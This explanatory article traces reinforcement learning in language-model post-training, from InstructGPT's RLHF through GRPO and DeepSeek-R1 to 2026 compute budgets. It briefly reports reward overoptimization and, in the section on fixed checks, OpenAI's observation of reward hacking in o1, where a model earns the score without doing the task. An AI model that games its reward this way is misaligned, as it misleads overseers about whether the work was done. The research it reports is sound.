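# Reinforcement learning after pretraining, and which kinds of work it teaches AI to do

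## How language models were trained before late 2024

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text. Any changes developers make to the weights afterwards are called post-training. This includes fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

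Until late 2024, reinforcement learning was a small last step in training, used mostly to make a fluent text predictor follow instructions. In the best-documented case, it took less than a fiftieth as much compute as pretraining. According to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), it now takes more compute than pretraining. Reinforcement learning stayed small for so long because the older method had a specific weakness.

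### Pretraining and the base model

Pretraining needs no human labels, because the text itself contains the correct answers. The model is given the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this at every position in the text collection.

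OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to the compute table in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). At six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations. This equals 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit researchers often use. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

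Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned many facts, styles and skills. When given a request, it continues the text, which may not answer the request. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give a hand-picked but typical example. They asked GPT-3, in French, to write a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced more story assignments of the same sort, which could plausibly follow such a sentence on a web page.

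The obvious way to teach a pretrained model to answer requests is to fine-tune it on examples. People write good answers to a few thousand requests, and the model trains on those answers by predicting the next token, as in pretraining. This works, but people have to write every example, and the model learns only to imitate what they wrote.

### Reinforcement learning in one formula

Reinforcement learning replaces the written example with a score. The model receives a prompt and writes an attempt, drawing each token from its own probabilities. A grader assigns the attempt a number. An update to the weights follows, and the cycle repeats with the changed model. The basic rule for the update is the policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for the model that acts):

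∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

x is the prompt, y is a complete attempt, R is its score, and π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that attempt. J is the model's expected score, ∇ gives the direction to move the weights to increase the quantity that follows it, and E is an average over the model's own attempts. For each attempt, training finds the change to the weights that would make it more likely, then moves them that way in proportion to the score. If the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, only successful attempts contribute to the update. In practice, developers usually subtract an average score first, so that below-average attempts become less likely.

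Pretraining uses nearly the same formula as reinforcement learning. Replacing the score with 1 and the attempt with a passage of existing text turns the rule into next-token prediction. But pretraining rewards the model for matching existing text token by token, regardless of the text's quality. Reinforcement learning rewards the result of a whole attempt, however the model reached it, so in principle the model can find solutions nobody wrote down.

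A drawback of reinforcement learning is that it gives the model little information per attempt. An attempt of several hundred tokens receives a single score, which doesn't show which tokens helped or hurt. A model that never succeeds at a task has nothing to learn from. Training also requires a way to score every one of many thousands of attempts.

### InstructGPT

Most requests to GPT-3 had no answer that a program could check. Ouyang and colleagues found that open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests in their data. So they trained another model to predict which answers people prefer, and used its predictions as the score. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Earlier teams had used it on simulated robots, Atari games and text summaries. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to general requests, and Lambert calls the three training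 stages of their model, InstructGPT, the canonical recipe.

The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written for roughly 13,000 prompts. About 40 contractors worked on the project over its course.

Next came the reward model. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and a model with 6 billion parameters learned from the pairs by minimising

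loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

where r is the reward model's score for an answer and σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that people prefer either one, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The trained reward model picked the answer its own labellers preferred about 72% of the time, and about 70% of the time for labellers it had not learned from. That sounds poor, but the labellers only agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

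Reinforcement learning was the last stage. The model made 256,000 attempts at about 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scored every attempt without human review. The team used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much a single update can change the model. They already knew that the model could exploit errors in the reward model, so they subtracted a penalty from the score whenever the model's probabilities drifted from those it had after fine-tuning.

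For the largest model, the budget looked like this:

| Step | Training material | Compute (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (GPT-3) | 300 billion tokens | 3,640 |
| Fine-tuning on written answers | about 13,000 prompts | 4.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 prompts, 256,000 attempts | 60 |

The reinforcement learning run used about 1.6% as much compute as pretraining. Reinforcement learning itself used less than that, because the run also trained on ordinary pretraining text, eight examples for each attempt, to recover performance the model had lost on tests of reading comprehension and translation.

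This training was inexpensive but had a large effect. Labellers preferred the full-size InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They also preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, this kind of training was more cost-effective than building bigger models.

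The training mostly changed how models behaved, though. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores on multiple-choice exam questions of 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the model after RLHF. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from pretraining, so anyone who wanted a more capable model in 2023 had good reason to spend money there. The report was also the first prominent public use of the word "post-training".

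### Why more of it did not help

The evidence that a bigger budget would have been wasted comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). It studies how the quality people care about changes as a model trains harder against a learned imitation of that quality. Measuring this with human judges would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of true human judgment. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

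The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed at first, levelled off, and fell. For reinforcement learning the gold score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. More exactly, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the trained model's answers of the log of how much more probable each has become. The constant α sets how fast quality rises early on, and β sets how strongly the decline bites. A little calculus puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance the gold score is back where it started, and all the gain has gone. (The formula fails very close to d = 0, where it has infinite slope.)

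Gao and colleagues attribute the decline to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, if the longer answer was usually the better one in the labelled pairs, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. This does no harm until training pushes the language model to write answers far longer than any in the data. They mention seeing this in other experiments with InstructGPT's set-up, where models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been better. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

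Several remedies helped without removing the peak. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, which moves the peak further out and makes it higher. More labelled pairs also helped, though below about 2,000 pairs the proxies barely beat chance. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out. They calculated that collecting fresh human comparisons partway through and retraining the reward model should also help, but this means paying people again at each round. In their runs, the drift penalty that InstructGPT used worked like stopping early and did not improve quality at a given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

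The experiment used a stand-in for human judgment and a single family of models, so its exact constants may not hold in other settings. The formula's general shape has more support. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality.

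In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI trained more than 20 models of 9 to 200 billion parameters, varying one component of RLHF at a time. With over 200,000 training prompts, the reward rose steadily throughout, but results on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, improved quickly and then nearly levelled off. The 9-billion-parameter model's MATH score rose from 48.2% to about 53%. Sampling four attempts per prompt instead of one helped, but going from eight to sixteen added little.

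Bigger models also gained less from RLHF. With the same reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests shrank from 4.4 points for the 9-billion-parameter model to 1.9 points for the 200-billion-parameter one. Gao and colleagues had seen the same tendency with two smaller models. Pretraining had become the main investment because its returns grew predictably with size and data, and on this evidence the returns from RLHF did not. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also reports a case in which performance fell as the share of newly collected training prompts rose from 10% to 50%.

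Hou and colleagues suspected inaccuracies in the reward model, though they could not rule out the training method itself. For mathematics and code, they had labels that marked each solution right or wrong, but they used those labels to train a reward model, then trained the language model against the reward model's estimates. The score was therefore still a prediction of correctness, which could be wrong.

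### Scoring answers by whether they are right

A few researchers had already tried using correctness directly. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), started from GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, and a set of questions with known answers. Their loop runs as follows:

1. Show the model a handful of worked examples, and have it write out its reasoning and an answer for every question.
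2. Keep the attempts that end in the right answer and discard the rest.
3. Where the model failed, tell it the right answer, ask for reasoning that leads there, and keep that too if it arrives. The hint is then deleted, as if the model had managed alone.
4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and start again with the improved version.

No human checks the reasoning. The procedure looks like fine-tuning, but Zelikman and colleagues show that it approximates the policy gradient with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Discarding the wrong attempts has the same effect as multiplying their contribution to the gradient by 0.

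On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% when given only worked examples and 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. STaR raised its score to 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned GPT-3 thirty times its size. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, STaR raised GPT-J's score from 3.1% to 10.7%.

The method works only if the starting model sometimes succeeds, and the older GPT-2 was too weak to get started even on addition. Without the hints, the model stopped improving once it solved no new problems. Unsound reasoning can also end in a right answer. A guess on a five-option question is right a fifth of the time, and the model is then trained on whatever reasoning came before the guess. Raising the randomness to get more varied attempts made this problem worse.

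*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, measured how often models reach right answers through faulty reasoning. It compared outcome supervision, which scores only the final answer, with process supervision, which gives feedback on each step. A 70-billion-parameter model got 41.5% of GSM8K math problems wrong when given only a few examples. Reinforcement learning on final answers alone cut that to 23.5%, almost as low as the 22.3% from fine-tuning on thousands of human-written solutions. But among the problems each model got right, human raters found a mistake in the reasoning 19.8% of the time after training on answers alone, compared with 11.4% after fine-tuning on human solutions. The raters disagreed considerably, so the gap is approximate.

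Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a much clearer advantage for step-by-step scoring. They had people mark individual steps in solutions to MATH problems as correct, incorrect or neutral, and trained a grader on about 800,000 of these labels, covering 75,000 solutions. The grader estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. For comparison, they trained another grader on final answers only. To test each grader, they had a fixed model write many solutions to a problem, used the grader to choose one, and checked whether its final answer was correct.

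The step-by-step grader chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the MATH test problems. On questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and competition exams, which the models could not have seen before, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the final-answer grader and 61.3% for a majority vote among the solutions. Because the two graders had learned from different data, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller scale with identical solutions, and the step-by-step grader again did better. They attributed its advantage to credit assignment. Most solutions to a hard problem are wrong, and a grader trained only on final answers gets little information about where a long solution went wrong. They explained the near-tie at DeepMind by noting that Uesato and colleagues had collected only about 10,000 step labels, and that a little step-by-step feedback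 works about as well as a lot of final-answer feedback.

So in 2023 the evidence leaned towards scoring the steps. But step labels were expensive because people had to read solutions line by line, whereas a program could check the final answer to any MATH problem almost for free. Hou and colleagues later produced step labels automatically, by testing how often the model reached the right answer from each intermediate point. The resulting grader did better on mathematics, but showed no consistent advantage on the science and programming questions that its step labels did not cover.

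Lightman and colleagues had also used their graders only to choose among finished solutions. They did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, but described that training as a natural next step.

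## 2024 to early 2025: rewards for answers that can be checked

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, identifies these two as the first models for which training on checked answers worked. Earlier attempts, including STaR, had either stayed small in scale or improved mathematics or coding while reducing overall performance.

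### o1 and its two curves

OpenAI did not publish o1's training tasks, algorithm or grader, so the public evidence was the test results. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time. The most prominent test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question exam for strong high-school students on which every answer is a whole number. On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o averaged 12% (1.8 correct answers), while o1 averaged 74% (11.1 correct answers) with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

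Two charts in the announcement mattered more than the scores. They show o1's AIME accuracy rising steadily with the compute OpenAI used for reinforcement learning and with the compute the model used to think before answering. The compute axes are logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute again. That is expensive, but pretraining had the same property, and companies had paid for it because the returns were predictable. RLHF had not offered similarly predictable returns from more compute.

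The charts cover a single exam, and OpenAI put no numbers on the compute axes. A commenter on the LessWrong post *o1 a technical primer* pointed out that the two axes probably differ enormously in scale. A company can afford to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, but it pays for thinking again with every question.

The improvement was also uneven. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, o1 ranked in the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o in the 11th. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 gained 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and less than 8 in biology. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge where GPT-4o already scored 88%, o1 gained less than 3 points. When OpenAI asked people to compare anonymous answers to open-ended requests, they strongly preferred the early version of o1 for data analysis, coding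 and mathematics, but did not prefer it for some language tasks.

### Tülu 3 names the method

In November 2024, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, gave this kind of training a name and a public recipe. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, released a family of models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, along with the data and code for every stage of post-training. For the last stage they kept the RLHF set-up and replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer:

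v(x, y) = 10 if answer y to prompt x is correct, and 0 otherwise

They called this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The rest of the method had already been used in InstructGPT, including the penalty for drifting from the starting model and PPO for the updates.

The training set held about 30,000 prompts. Some came from GSM8K and MATH, where a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. Others were instructions with constraints that a program can test, such as a minimum word count. Lambert recalls that the team first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. They changed the name because an answer can be checked even when there isn't a single correct one, such as when many different programs pass the same tests or many different essays reach 400 words.

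The gains from RLVR were modest, and it looked like a useful final step in training. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, but its average over all tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70-billion-parameter model barely changed. The 405-billion-parameter model improved from 59.9% to 67.3% on MATH, but about half of that gain recovered what it had lost in the preceding stage, which trained on human-style preferences.

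Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's score to the result of the check. The check alone worked better, and adding the score made results noisier.

### GRPO, step by step

PPO, as InstructGPT and Tülu 3 used it, needs an extra network called a value model. Given a partly written attempt, the value model predicts the score the finished attempt will get. This prediction is used to measure whether the attempt turned out better or worse than expected. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it adds a great deal of memory and computation. Predicting the score also gets harder as reasoning gets longer, because a model that revises its work may contradict what it wrote earlier.

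A DeepSeek team removed the value model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), judges each attempt against other attempts at the same question. One round works like this:

1. The current model writes G separate attempts at a question.
2. A grader gives each attempt a score, r₁ to r_G.
3. The training program converts each score into an advantage, which measures how far the attempt stands above or below its group:

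 Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

4. Every token in attempt i receives the advantage Aᵢ. An update to the weights makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.
5. Two brakes limit the change. Clipping removes the incentive to move an attempt's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

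The updated model then writes fresh attempts, and the round repeats.

Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at a problem and 2 are correct, with a score of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. If only 1 attempt in 8 had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so training reinforces a correct attempt more strongly when correct attempts are rare.

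GRPO gives every token in a correct attempt the same credit, including those in mistaken steps that the model later corrected. This is the credit-assignment problem that led Lightman and colleagues to score individual steps. GRPO does not address it directly and relies on many attempts to average the errors out.

The 2024 version of GRPO still scored attempts with a learned reward model, as Hou and colleagues did, and used 64 attempts per question. It brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 88.2% on GSM8K and 51.7% on MATH. GRPO's advantage over PPO is mostly practical. In a later DeepSeek comparison on MATH, PPO did much worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but nearly as well after careful tuning.

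### When a group of attempts teaches nothing

If the attempts in a group are all wrong or all right, each score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The formula divides zero by zero here, and in practice the training program sets the result to zero.) The group then provides no information about which attempts to favour, so the compute used to generate them is wasted.

The chance of avoiding this is easy to derive. Let p be the pass rate, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and let the G attempts be independent. All of them succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. These two outcomes can't happen together, so

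P(the group holds both successes and failures) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 83.2% | 97.2% | over 99.9% |
| 2% | 14.9% | 27.6% | 72.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so a problem the model solves 98% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 2% of the time. For very low pass rates, the formula is close to G × p. More attempts help, but slowly. A problem with a 0.1% pass rate needs 693 attempts for an even chance of a mixed group. If the pass rate is zero, no number of attempts is enough, so this kind of training can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally.

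Even on ordinary training sets, many groups are uninformative because every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to about 216,000 mathematics problems with recorded pass rates and found that 44% of groups would be uninformative with 8 attempts per problem. They proved that, for right-or-wrong scores, the standard deviation sets the strength of the update from a mixed group, so the update is strongest when half the attempts succeed. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, throws out the uninformative groups and draws new ones. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which gives very hard and very easy problems less weight than they have in GRPO.

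Developers can also choose problems whose difficulty suits the model. *DRIFT* (2026) treats pass rates between 20% and 80% as the useful range, because at those rates at least 83.2% of groups of 8 contain both right and wrong answers. Groups can also stop providing a training signal partway through a run. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) describes a run in which 85% of groups provided no signal at the worst point, so the model effectively stopped changing.

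Attempts don't have to be compared with their own group, and scoring them differently relaxes the condition somewhat. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes giving every correct attempt +1 and every wrong one −1, regardless of how the rest of the group did. Training on a group of failures then makes those failures less likely, which on average raises the chance that a later attempt succeeds. But the expected update is proportional to the gradient of the pass rate, which shrinks as the pass rate approaches zero, so a model that almost never succeeds still learns almost nothing.

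However, the pass rate on a problem can change during training. As a model improves on problems within its reach, it may start to succeed occasionally on harder ones, which then produce mixed groups too.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek combined GRPO with a fixed check and ran it at a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero. The team skipped the usual fine-tuning on human-written answers because they suspected that human examples would restrict the kinds of reasoning the model could discover. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token.

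The prompt required the model to write its reasoning in one marked section and its answer in another. The score gave equal weight to answering correctly and following this format, and it did not depend on the quality of the reasoning.

Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions with 16 attempts apiece, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. That is about 20 times InstructGPT's 256,000. At first, an attempt could run to 32,768 tokens. The team doubled this limit at step 8,200, after which both accuracy and response length jumped. Tülu 3's 70-billion-parameter model had a limit of 2,048 tokens. R1-Zero's training took about 101,000 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 12,000 for the RLVR run on Tülu 3's largest model. The two projects differed in starting model, scale and token limit, so their results can't show which of these mattered most.

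*DeepSeek-R1*, as published in Nature in September 2025, reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% with a majority vote among several attempts. The first version of the paper, from January 2025, gave 71.0% instead of 77.9%. Either gain is far larger than any RLHF had produced on such problems.

The model's progress at different difficulty levels fits the condition for learning. In their supplement, Guo and colleagues report that accuracy on the easier MATH problems, levels 1 to 3, quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there. On the hardest level, it rose from about 55% to 90% over the run.

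R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, although length earned no reward. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. Guo and colleagues counted ten words they associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "but", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. Longer answers contain more of most words, so that count overstates the change. The word "wait" is better evidence because it hardly appeared in early training, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. Researchers still disagree about whether training creates such habits or makes rare ones common.

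Memorised answers explain little of the gain on AIME 2024. DeepSeek collected the last of its pretraining text in July 2024, after the questions came out, so the model could have seen them. The team deleted passages that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but admitted that this would miss paraphrases. However, the finished R1 model scored 75% on AIME 2025, which appeared after its training, nearly as high as its score on AIME 2024.

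The other objection is that the base model might have learned to reason from o1 or other OpenAI models, because its pretraining text included web pages containing their answers. To test this, the team ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, an open mathematics model released in August 2024, a month before o1. After this training, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version its makers had trained to follow instructions.

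In DeepSeek's early attempts, smaller models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME and fell into repetition as their answers grew longer. Guo and colleagues conclude that the method needs a sufficiently capable base model. Size alone can't explain the failures, since Qwen2-Math-7B improved despite being the same size as one of the failed models. A better explanation is that pretraining on mathematics had given Qwen2-Math-7B a high enough initial pass rate. This would also explain why, as Lambert notes, several sources found such training viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards.

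### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product. It mixed English and Chinese within a single answer, and its reasoning was hard to read. It scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, a test of following formatting instructions, where DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, built on the same base, scored 86.1%. To get a usable model, the team went back to the base model and alternated fine-tuning with reinforcement learning:

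1. They collected R1-Zero's correct, readable solutions to a few thousand problems, had people and another model rewrite them in a conversational style, and fine-tuned the base model on the result. This produced Dev1.
2. They ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with fixed checks, plus a reward for keeping to one language. This produced Dev2.
3. They sampled many solutions from the model trained in step 2 and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other work, and fine-tuned the base model afresh on the whole set. This produced Dev3.
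4. They ran reinforcement learning again for 1,700 steps. Reasoning problems kept their fixed checks, and learned reward models scored general requests for helpfulness and safety. This produced R1.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | 59.0% | 1,534 | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | 74.0% | 1,687 | 72.0% | 55.8% |
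| Dev3 | 78.1% | 1,746 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 2,029 | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The table shows that scores rose most on the kinds of work being rewarded. Reinforcement learning on checked problems, between Dev1 and Dev2, added 15 points on AIME but only 0.3 on IF-Eval. The last stage, which introduced the preference rewards, added 1.7 points on AIME and 25.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a GPT-4 model judges which of two answers to an open-ended request is better. The fixed checks in that stage continued to improve programming, raising the Codeforces rating by 283.

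The order of the training stages probably mattered. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, argues that the team had to train the model's reasoning with fixed checks before they could safely add learned preference rewards.

Dev3 matched R1-Zero on AIME through imitation alone, by fine-tuning on solutions that an earlier model had found by trial and error. The same method, which takes little compute once a large model has found good solutions, also worked on other companies' models. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, reached 72.6% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on R1's 800,000 examples, compared with 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of its own reinforcement learning.

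### Why mathematics and code came first

In early 2025, the method needed problems that a program could grade without human help. Every problem on DeepSeek's training list met this requirement. The list had 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bugs from real software projects, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The team included mathematics problems with numerical answers but left out proofs because it had no reliable way to check them.

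Mathematics and code had other advantages. Exams and contests had already produced large collections of problems with known answers, ranging from easy to extremely hard. Each problem fits in a short text and needs nothing from the outside world. DeepSeek's pretraining text also contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model could already solve some of the problems, which GRPO requires.

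Code took more preparation because contest sites don't publish their test cases. The team had a model write programs that generated new ones. They discarded any test that a known correct solution failed and, from the rest, kept those that caught known wrong solutions.

R1 was also weak at larger software tasks, but for a different reason. Running the tests took so long that it slowed training, so Guo and colleagues used little reinforcement learning on these tasks. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. The team had no dependable score for writing, so they relied on human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

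### Over-optimisation with a fixed check

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, quality fell because training pushed the model towards answers unlike any the reward model had learned from. A program that compares a final number with a stored answer hasn't learned from examples, so it stays equally accurate throughout training, however strange the model's reasoning becomes. DeepSeek could therefore let R1-Zero drift a long way. The team set the drift penalty to a small value and replaced the reference copy used to measure drift with the latest model every 400 steps.

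The old problem returned when they used a learned reward. In one run that used the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces problems fell, so they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

They gave up on step-by-step scoring for similar reasons, although evidence from 2023 had favoured it. In general reasoning, it was hard to define a step and harder to judge whether one was correct. The model being trained was also likely to exploit a learned grader of steps, and retraining the grader took more compute. Guo and colleagues found such a grader useful for choosing among finished answers but not worth the extra compute in large-scale training, though they caution that their failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

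A fixed check measures only part of what people want. A lucky guess on a multiple-choice question earns full marks, as it did in STaR. A program can pass every test and still contain a bug. In its tests of o1, OpenAI reported instances of reward hacking, in which a model earns the score without doing the task as intended.

Training hard on a few checkable skills can also damage others. When Lambert and colleagues loosened the drift penalty in Tülu 3, the model moved further from its starting point and its average score across all tests usually fell. The answer checks stayed accurate but covered only the skills in the training set.

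### The response to R1

DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its method in detail, so other developers could build on a method that worked. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes an outside researcher who called the model "quite influential" among AI researchers. Lambert lists 25 other notable reports on reasoning models from 2025, by companies and research groups in several countries.

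The low cost of training made the method look even more promising. R1-Zero and R1 together cost about $294,000 to train, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour and not counting the base model or earlier experiments. By Lambert's calculation, R1's reinforcement learning took only about 5% as many GPU-hours as its pretraining, so developers had plenty of room to do more of it.

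## 2025 to 2026: reinforcement learning outgrows pretraining

Developers used much of that room within two years. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3, with a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. But it started so low that the totals stayed modest. In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small, especially compared with pretraining.

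### GPT-5 and the smaller training budget

OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5, released that February. Every earlier GPT model had used more than its predecessor. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute, attributes the change to post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models got 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it took far less additional compute because the post-training budget was so small.

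In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. If the $2 million were spent on reasoning methods instead, $20 million of pretraining would be enough for the same performance, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold cut in pretraining is a rough estimate that varies with the benchmark. The example also leaves out experiments, and with those included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

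OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks time was the main obstacle, because experiments on larger models are slower, good post-training data was scarce, and Anthropic's models were already ahead in coding. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same base model, GPT-4o. By its account, post-training supplied 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's main models.

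Other companies scaled up post-training later. Kourabi and Patel estimated post-training compute at around 5% of pretraining compute for Alibaba's Qwen models in January 2026, and at probably less than 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch.

### Beam and Inkling 2 Small

By late 2026, two developers had disclosed enough to show reinforcement learning taking more GPU time than pretraining. Lambert set their figures beside DeepSeek-R1's:

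| Model | Pretraining (GPU-hours) | Reinforcement learning (GPU-hours) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 million | about 0.44 million | about 4 times |

Beam, an open-weight model from the American company Reflection AI, has 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. According to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning ran on about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks and generated over 100 million attempts. That is about 19 times as many as for R1-Zero and 390 times as many as for InstructGPT.

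Such a run also uses CPUs, which GPU-hours don't count. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Reflection started about 1.3 billion sandboxes, the isolated computing environments in which the model practises, including those for evaluations and experiments. The company's use peaked at 883,006 virtual CPUs across 23 clusters.

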